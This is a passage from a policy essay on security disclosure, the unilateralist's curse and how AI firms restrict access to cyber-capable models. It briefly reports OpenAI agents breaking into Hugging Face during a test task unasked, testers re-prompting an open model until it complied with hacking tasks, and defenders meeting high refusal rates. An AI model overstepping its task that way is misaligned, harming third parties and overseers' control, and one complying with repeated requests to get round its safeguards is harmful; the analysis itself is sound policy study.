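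### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

Schneier had claimed from experience that publicity makes companies repair their products. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a commercial database of flaws, and estimated the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment if it had not already done so. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For illustration, if a maker's chance of releasing a patch on any day rose from one per cent to two and a half, the median wait would fall from about ten weeks to about four.

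The researchers could not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that became public early. Software makers also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. Disclosure by a public body that makers take seriously may therefore achieve more than disclosure by an unknown person on a mailing list.

Disclosure also helps attackers, though by how much is less certain. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied traffic to fourteen honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them was suspicious. They matched it to 328 known flaws in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Using flaws that were still secret as a control group, they estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per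 machine per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48.

These averages are fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, and nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons between periods. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, the effect of publication fell to 0.11, and patches appeared to increase attacks slightly. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which is how a spy would probably use a secret flaw, so the study may understate the danger of secrecy.

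Patches may give attackers information too. When a maker published a flaw together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without one. Attackers can study what the patch changes and work out what was wrong, so repairing a flaw reveals something about it even if the maker never announces it.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed only in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started earlier, spread faster and reached more targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. The effect was greater when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

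### Why a fixed date changes the maker's incentives

Publicizing a vulnerability makes companies patch it faster, but it also gives attackers a head start. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is meant to speed up patching without helping attackers. The researcher tells the software's maker privately and says when the details will be published, whether or not a patch exists.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can repair a flaw urgently for £100,000 or wait nine months for the next planned release and repair it for £40,000. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost customers £20,000 a month and the company loses £2,000 a month in business. Waiting saves the company £60,000 and loses it £18,000, so it waits, and its customers lose £180,000. Now suppose the researcher who found the flaw will publish it after three months, and that the company would then lose £15,000 a month. Waiting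 would lose the company £96,000 to save £60,000, so it repairs the flaw before the deadline, and the researcher does not have to publish details of an unrepaired flaw.

The deadline works only if the company believes the researcher will keep to it. If the researcher extends it whenever the company asks, the company is back to the first calculation. But if the researcher keeps to it after the company has failed to meet it, customers suffer for the company's delay. Economists modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, with a public body that sets the protected period and a company that responds to it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang summarise an early version of this work as finding that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is the best policy, and that a shorter protected period can push companies to deliver patches on time.

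| Policy | When the details come out | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|
| CERT in its early years | When a fix is ready | The maker |
| Culp's proposal, 2001 | A general warning when the patch is complete; no instructions | The maker |
| Full disclosure | At once | The researcher |
| CERT/CC from 2000 | Usually 45 days after it contacts the maker | CERT/CC |
| Google's Project Zero | After 90 days, or 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline | Project Zero, under a published rule |

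Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft objected that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. Google then added a grace period of up to fourteen days for makers with a patch on the way. Between 2019 and 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule, and makers fixed 93 per cent of them. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, though makers were improving their security for other reasons too. Google competes with several of these companies, but the team applies the same deadline to Google's own products.

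### When AI systems find the flaws

The case for a deadline depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw sooner if it tried. That is less likely when AI systems find flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of them still unpatched. Anthropic had people check reports before sending them on, and promised to publish details within 90 days plus a further 45. It also published coded fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove what it had found. Gregory Breit made physicists a similar offer in 1940, promising to print their withheld papers with the original dates.

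Suppose a volunteer project can repair at most five flaws a week and receives a thousand genuine reports on the same day. After ninety days it will have repaired about 65, and publishing the other 935 would help attackers without speeding up repairs. Projects also receive many reports that are not genuine. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying rewards for finding flaws after a flood of worthless reports, many written by AI.

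AI also gives a reason to shorten deadlines. If one AI system can find a flaw, a criminal's system may soon find it too, so each extra week of silence protects users less than it used to. Finders with powerful tools could ease the conflict by sending a tested patch with each report and sending reports no faster than a project can handle them. Automated patching is becoming practical. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

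Project Zero has tried another way to shorten the wait. Since July 2025, it has been testing a policy of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw. Companies that build the product into their own can then prepare for the patch, and outsiders can see how long the maker takes. Someone still has to decide who learns the details first. Schneier complained in 2001 that CERT gave its paying subscribers early access, which created a group of insiders. An AI company with thousands of unpublished flaws has to make the same choice on a much larger scale.

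## Deferring to the group: the unilateralist's curse and the historical record

Someone who finds a software flaw rarely knows how many other people have found it and kept quiet. If one of them publishes, the others' silence achieves nothing. Physicists who could measure the neutrons released by fission in 1939 were in the same position. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any member of a group can act alone, each should hold back more than their own judgment suggests, even if nobody in the group is selfish or careless. This argument for restraint does not depend on trusting whoever asks for it. The three had made the same case in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), which differs from the published version in ways that matter here.

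### Why the most optimistic person decides

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" opens with an example in which a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He meant well, but he was the most optimistic member of the group, and only his opinion affected the outcome.

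In the model, an action such as publishing has a true value to the common good, V, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. If V is negative, each person correctly holds back with probability F(−V). All N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one person wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V)^N.

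Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. If five people decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one wrongly acts is 58 per cent. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so tends to pay too much.

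The clearest historical example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. The paper also cites *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that fission might cause an enormous explosion. He told nobody until war broke out, then confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors write that this triggered Britain's bomb project, which gives Rotblat too much credit, since George Thomson had decided that spring to warn the British government. They say it may be too soon to judge whether either disclosure was a mistake.

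The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If V is +1 and any of five people can veto the action, the chance of a wrongful veto is again 58 per cent. This applies to officials who keep secrets. In 1978 Bobby Inman imposed secrecy on Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler although two of the three groups of NSA staff involved opposed the secrecy. A majority vote among the groups would have let Nicolai sell the device.

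The unilateralist's curse can also apply to warnings. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies it to campaigners for AI systems that might be conscious. In its example, one organisation, no more foolish than the others, turns the subject into a political dispute, which harms the interests they all share. A doctor deciding in 1924 whether to warn the public about leaded petrol was in a similar position, so the argument can be used against raising an alarm as easily as for withholding research.

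### Ways to lift the curse

The paper's remedy, the principle of conformity, is for people in this situation to "reduce [their] likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group stops acting, or failing to act, too often. The paper suggests several ways of doing this.

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasons. But the people involved may not know of one another, and they may still disagree after talking. When the dispute is about whether to release information, sharing it may be what some of them fear.

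People can also correct for the curse on their own by asking what an action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, much as experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues worked through a case in which the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations or put a single number on what is at stake.

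Their last suggestion is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Any rule that gives the decision to one person would help, even a rule that the tallest decides, because the group would then make mistakes no more often than one person does. They propose three more practical rules:

1. Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
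2. Hold a majority vote among the people able to act, and obey the result.
3. If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if you think a majority would approve.

In their calculations for five people, a majority vote did almost as well as someone who knew the true value.

An incumbent would naturally prefer the first rule, which is to defer to existing institutions. Its advantage is that people already accept those institutions, so they need not agree on a new procedure. "The Unilateralist's Curse" acknowledges that the rule does little for international problems, because the country most optimistic about a project will allow it. The 2016 version adds that the rule "may sometimes recommend deferring to biased procedures or agents".

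The other two rules depend on who counts as a voter. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider the people able to act, partly because they are easy to identify. But people who thought an action harmful may never have acquired the means to do it, which tilts the vote towards going ahead. The people the action would affect may have no vote. They are hard to include when the question is whether to reveal a secret, because they would have to learn it first. A note in the 2013 version suggests that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. Insiders would then be speaking for people they are keeping uninformed. The AEC officials who withheld the plutonium reports in 1947, for example, would have been poor judges of what the patients' families wanted.

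### The objections the authors raised, and what they cut

Both versions of "The Unilateralist's Curse" concede that it is "not at all clear" from history that universal conformity would have done good. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. The main example in the 2013 version is Galileo. Under the principle of conformity, he seemingly should have obeyed the Catholic Church and dropped his work on the Earth's motion around the Sun, an implication that version calls "embarrassing".

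They replied that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, or that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much, so that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 version added that humanity may have been lucky, because if all the gambles on science and invention amount to one large bet, that bet could have been unwise and still have paid off.

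These replies lead to different advice. If past outcomes were due to luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people still defer too much, adopting the principle could make matters worse. The 2013 version compared this to wearing a good new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raised the possibility that people's instinct to conform already corrects for the curse.

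Bostrom and colleagues argue that scientists today probably feel less pressure to defer than they did in Galileo's time, because prizes go to original work. The historical cases only partly support this. The French physicists cared about credit in 1939. But Martin Hellman's students stood silent on stage in 1977 while he gave their talks, and Clair Patterson reportedly lost research contracts after he challenged the experts on lead. The pressure to conform seems to have been strongest where the established institution had money or the law on its side.

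The 2013 version also had a separate heading for the objection that conformity may help groups that are already powerful. One example was a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if they are bad at deferring to one another. The other example was Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the study presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. The American public might have voted differently, but the vote would have included only people who could leak the study.

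The published version dropped Galileo, the argument from luck, the boot and moccasin, the mafia bosses and the heading about powerful groups. It kept Ellsberg, but only as an example of the historical objection. Journal articles often lose material for space, and the same revision added the warning about biased procedures, so this was not simply a retreat from criticism. But the 2016 paper omits the general claim that a rule of deference can strengthen those who already have power.

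### Replies to the argument

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but questioned how often the curse matters, because societies have already built institutions that catch individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, which exists to find such problems. Markets even rely on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thought people should worry about the curse mainly where such protection is weak, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies.

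His example of a poorly regulated industry was leaded petrol. He was right that the US government of the 1920s was ill equipped to control pollution, but he went too far in implying that any harm would go unchallenged, since several cities banned the fuel in 1924. He wanted the designers to take more care, but that would have worked only if they had listened to people outside their companies. General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont all backed the product, so Thomas Midgley could have deferred to his peers and still sold it. Armstrong's comment on flu research is more accurate. He noted that scientists answered their critics partly with reviews by researchers with "closely aligned priorities".

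Hornbein (2020), in the online essay *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, argued that the historical record counts heavily against the principle. He listed people who acted alone and did great good, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back. He concluded that anyone who wants others to refrain should point to specific harms rather than rely on a general rule.

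That is good advice, but a list of heroes cannot show how often acting alone turns out well, and some of his examples do not test the model, which assumes that everyone has the same idea of the common good. Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Tubman led people out of slavery, but their opponents had a different idea of the common good. A commenter on Hornbein's post made the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted patients to live. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models a scientific community and finds mostly worse results when scientists prefer to agree with one another, by a process like the one that led doctors to reject Semmelweis's advice. Bostrom and colleagues can reply that they ask people to conform only in what they do. But publishing is also how scientists discover that they are wrong, so silence makes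 errors harder to find even when everyone goes on thinking independently.

A second online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, showed that the formula holds only for people who naively act on their own impressions. Suppose fifteen scientists are each right 75 per cent of the time about whether a paper will do good. One who favours publishing should notice that her decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are all following their impressions, fourteen equally reliable people must think the paper harmful, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, she can learn nothing about the others' views from their silence, and she should trust her own impression after all.

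Scientists acting alone can publish fewer harmful papers if each one who favours publishing does so only some of the time. If good and harmful papers are equally likely, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one, the best rate is about 15 per cent. A harmful paper would then appear about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone naively followed their impressions. A majority vote would approve it less than 2 per cent of the time. Voting therefore works much better than individual restraint, provided that the scientists' mistakes are independent.

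### When everyone in the group has the same interest

Mistakes are often not independent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote reduces bias only if individuals' biases are at least partly independent, but they do not calculate what happens otherwise. The following example, which is not in either version of their paper, extends their model using an invented size for the bias.

Suppose five people work for an institution that a publication would embarrass. Each sincerely rates the publication one unit lower than they otherwise would, in addition to making the same random errors as before. The table shows the chance that the publication appears if any one of them can release it alone, and if they decide by majority vote.

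| | Harmful publication (V = −1), acting alone | Harmful publication, majority vote | Useful publication (V = +0.5), acting alone | Useful publication, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 58% | 3% | Over 99% | 83% |
| Shared bias of −1 as well | 11% | Under 0.1% | 84% | 17% |

Without the bias, voting stops nearly all the harmful publications and still lets most of the useful ones through. With the bias, the group suppresses a useful publication five times out of six, although every member votes honestly. If any member could release it alone, it would appear 84 per cent of the time. But the bias also cuts the chance of a wrongful release by someone acting alone from 58 per cent to 11.

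Adding voters who share the same bias would make things worse. A majority of 101 such colleagues would approve the useful publication less than once in ten thousand votes. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its chance of error approaches the chance that something its members share makes each of them wrong more often than right. Even if the correlation between votes is only 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent ones. In the model in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), changing the number of votes needed does not remove the shared error either. Requiring fewer votes lets through more useful publications, but also more harmful ones.

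Voting therefore cancels independent errors but not the bias from an interest that all the voters share. Such a bias can also favour action. If five people stand to profit from a product with a true value of −1, and each overrates it by one unit, they will vote for it half the time, instead of 3 per cent of the time without the bias.

People with opposing interests make a better committee. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises Krishna Ladha's 1992 work, which showed that a majority can be more accurate when different groups err in opposite directions. Suppose that two of the five voters are the insiders above, two are journalists who overrate publication by one unit, and one has no bias. They would approve the useful publication 79 per cent of the time and the harmful one 5 per cent of the time. This committee does nearly as well as one with no bias, even though four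 of its five members are biased.

Acting alone is still risky. If 31 biased insiders could each release the harmful publication, the chance that at least one of them would do so is again over half. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that the curse could usefully offset a group's excessive pessimism, but they thought such cases might be rare. The example shows how a sincere vote can fail, but we can't infer from it how often this has happened, because nobody has measured the bias of any of the historical groups.

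### Which historical cases fit the model

The physicists' voluntary censorship in 1940 fits the unilateralist's curse best. Several laboratories could publish on fission, and most of their members wanted to keep a bomb from Germany. One paper, such as Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's on neptunium, could undo the benefit of the others' silence. Gregory Breit's committee gave physicists a group decision to defer to. The Paris team's refusal to withhold its results in 1939 fits less well, because the French physicists also had credit and money at stake.

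Bostrom and colleagues cite the pause on recombinant DNA research and the agreement at Asilomar as an example of the kind of new procedure they recommend. The pause fits well, since any laboratory could have broken it and none did. The vote that ended the pause is closer to the case of shared bias, because nobody at the meeting considered giving up the research. The threat of regulation may have offset some of that bias, however.

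The model does not capture the main disagreement over cryptography. Inman and Hellman were both estimating how much foreign governments would learn from published papers. But they also disagreed about the relative importance of reading foreign messages and protecting private ones, and averaging their estimates could not settle that. The model also assumes that an action has a fixed value, but a researcher who promises to publish a software flaw after 90 days gives the maker a reason to fix it first, which changes the value of publishing.

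The tobacco companies do not fit the model of the unilateralist's curse, because they were not trying to serve the common good. Uncertainty was not their problem either, since by 1958 scientists in their own laboratories believed that smoking caused lung cancer. A company chemist who imagined a vote among his colleagues on whether to tell the public would have been consulting people with an interest in keeping it secret.

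## Restricting access to AI models and research

The company that builds the most capable AI model decides for itself how much to share and with whom, because for some months nobody else can release anything like it. AI companies have often given safety as their reason for holding back, and they have usually had commercial interests as well.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, the company at first released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released four sizes over nine months while studying the risks with outside partners, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

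Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to win publicity, and complained that nobody could test its claims without the model. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own replication of the largest version of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. By then OpenAI had found only minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large. Stability AI had less control over the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2022 someone leaked the model twelve days after the company began offering it through a hosted service, before its release for download.

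In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how the company had assembled the training data. It gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told a reporter that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 while largely explaining how it worked, but it sold access to GPT-4 and withheld technical details that would have been more useful to rival companies than to spammers.

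### The marginal-risk test

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging such a release by its marginal risk, the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do without it. They found existing research insufficient to measure marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

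On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It warned that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). To show how the test works, the steps below apply the six listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) to GLM-5.3. The scores come from Z.ai's own tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

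1. Specify the threat. A criminal wants to attack people who use the Firefox browser, through a flaw that its maker, Mozilla, has fixed in its public code but not yet in users' copies.
2. Assess the risk without the new model. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw, and older open-weight models could help them. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, Z.ai's previous model scored 24.4 per cent and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2.
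3. Assess existing defences. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so the criminal has only a short time to act.
4. Estimate what the release adds. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, 22 points more than Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. To get the marginal risk, one would compare that price with the cost of the same exploit from Kimi K3 or a hired expert.
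5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. Mozilla could ship fixes faster, or hide them until they are ready, which is awkward for a project that develops its software in public.
6. State the assumptions. ExploitBench scores apparently include credit for partial progress. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, it never managed the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

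On this evidence, the release probably added some risk for Firefox users. The result depends heavily on which model is used for comparison in step 2. Against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78 per cent, GLM-5.3 would seem to add nothing, but a criminal would first have to get access to Mythos 5 or get around its safeguards. Comparing each open model only with the last one can also hide a large total increase made up of modest ones. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the best open-weight score rose by 30 points in about two months.

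*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues proposed this test. It adds that a comparison on release day misses later changes to a model, such as the removal of its safety training.

### Who gets the fuller version

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built an attack that could run commands on a computer once its browser opened a particular file. OpenAI put Astra on general sale, but the public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit.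 A small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got the advanced functions first. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three levels of access that Anthropic introduced in October, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes OpenAI's two levels.

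| Level | Who may qualify | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | General models with fewer blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations whose authorised work includes writing exploits or simulating attacks | Models trained for security work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Teams protecting their own systems, maintainers of open-source software, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Malware analysis and checking flaws |
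| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks; ransomware stays blocked |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The fewest blocks |

OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring and legal statements about intended use. Anthropic vets applicants for its top level of access together with the US government. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, went to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November.

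The access levels differ greatly. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as getting past a login check. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Daybreak Blue customers, while the specialised model for Daybreak Red completed 95 per cent. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 fifty attempts at simulated multistage attacks. The model succeeded in none with ordinary access, because the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. It succeeded in four with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. Many defenders do not need to run such attacks, but those who do depend on the company to decide their level of access.

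### How many months restriction buys

Restricting a closed model keeps its skills from criminals only until an open-weight model catches up. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, on its overall index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest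 closed American models.

Astra reached its first customers in early September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the range AISI found, anyone will be able to download a model with hacking skills similar to Astra's starting sometime between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber skills, at the slow end of AISI's range.

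The lag also depends on the skill. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming software flaws, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier, scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. If Z.ai's figures are right, restricting Mythos 5 delayed others very little in finding flaws and longer in exploiting them.

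Restricting access delays misuse less if criminals can trick the public version into helping. In OpenAI's test of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, so about one in twelve got past that layer of protection, though OpenAI has others. Restriction may delay misuse longer if it slows developers who train their own models on a stronger model's answers, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives them fewer answers to copy. Slowing these developers would also protect the company's commercial lead.

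Defenders have used periods of restricted access to find software flaws. Partners in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models from April 2026, had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure is Anthropic's, based on a survey of some partners, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired. Z.ai's two-week delay gave partners time to test GLM-5.3, but it was hardly long enough for the world's software makers to prepare for the model.

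### The developer as source, judge and seller

An AI developer creates the dangerous capability, judges how dangerous it is and sells access to it. Few of the earlier incumbents did all three. The NSA judged cryptographers' papers but had no product on the market, and the health officials who withheld their reviewers' names did not sell the viruses under review. Ethyl came closest, since it sold leaded petrol and employed Kehoe to study it, but its judgement let it sell more. AI companies turn away customers when they rate a model as dangerous, which is a reason to take their ratings more seriously.

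AI companies also earn money from the customers they admit. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Microsoft among the first partners. Several of the partners sell security products, so a small rival without access may struggle to compete. Schneier's complaint about CERT's paying subscribers applies here too.

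Still, the companies do not seem to be charging as much as they can. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. No evidence like the tobacco companies' memos has come to light that either company exaggerated a danger to raise its prices. The evidence suggests only that both foresaw that restricted access would be valuable to sell.

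Outsiders have more evidence about what AI models can do than about how companies decide who gets access to them. AISI and CAISI test closed models as well as open ones. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most hacking tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, a security lab named in OpenAI's safety documentation, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks. However, OpenAI has not named Astra's first testers, and its figures on refused requests come from a test that it designed and ran itself. Rejected applicants have no outside body to appeal to. Companies could publish how many applications they rejected, and on what grounds, without teaching anyone to hack.

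The company also judges when a restriction can end. In early June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos widely. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which passed some risky requests to a weaker model. The statement and the release may be consistent, because Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it conceded that Fable 5's would also be triggered by legitimate work. But nobody outside the company could tell whether Fable 5 met the standard.

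Critics have sometimes influenced the terms. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its policy on sharing Glasswing findings amid this pressure.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a more lasting check, a neutral board that would choose who gets early access to a model. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that an independent body might be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing. By November, Anthropic was still choosing the members, with government help only at the top level. The government is not neutral either, since it was among the first to test Astra's full abilities.

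### The arguments over open weights

The best argument for restriction is that nobody can reverse an open release. A company can monitor and ban users of a closed model, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company can do none of this once people have copies of the weights, and that they can often remove a model's safety training easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

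Real incidents support concern about what AI models can do, but not always about releasing them openly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, while working on a test task. No customer had asked them to, so limits on customers' access would not have prevented it. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

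Advocates of open models also argue that open release spreads power more widely. Kapoor and colleagues counted competition and a wider distribution of decision-making among its benefits. Under the access schemes, a few American companies decide which of the world's defenders can use the best tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. An open-weight model gives them an alternative that no company can take away. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights.

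Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since a large technology company can start using a new model within days, while a hospital depends on its suppliers.

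A company that withholds its own model restrains only itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 17 August, when he warned that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. This came close to asking for restraint from a competitor that gives away models like those OpenAI sells, only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The warning could still be correct, and the Firefox study in October gave it some support.

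Companies that release open models have commercial interests too. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and Z.ai sells subscriptions to the models it gives away. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on a company blog, the model's licence requires some companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, in practice the big cloud providers, to pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Criminals who download the weights will not apply for a review, so the clause mainly gives Z.ai power over companies that could sell its model at a lower price than it does.

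## Calls from AI companies and their staff for rules and a slower pace

Several AI companies have limited access to their own models and have also asked governments to restrain the whole industry, themselves included. Critics suspect them of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

### The charge of regulatory capture

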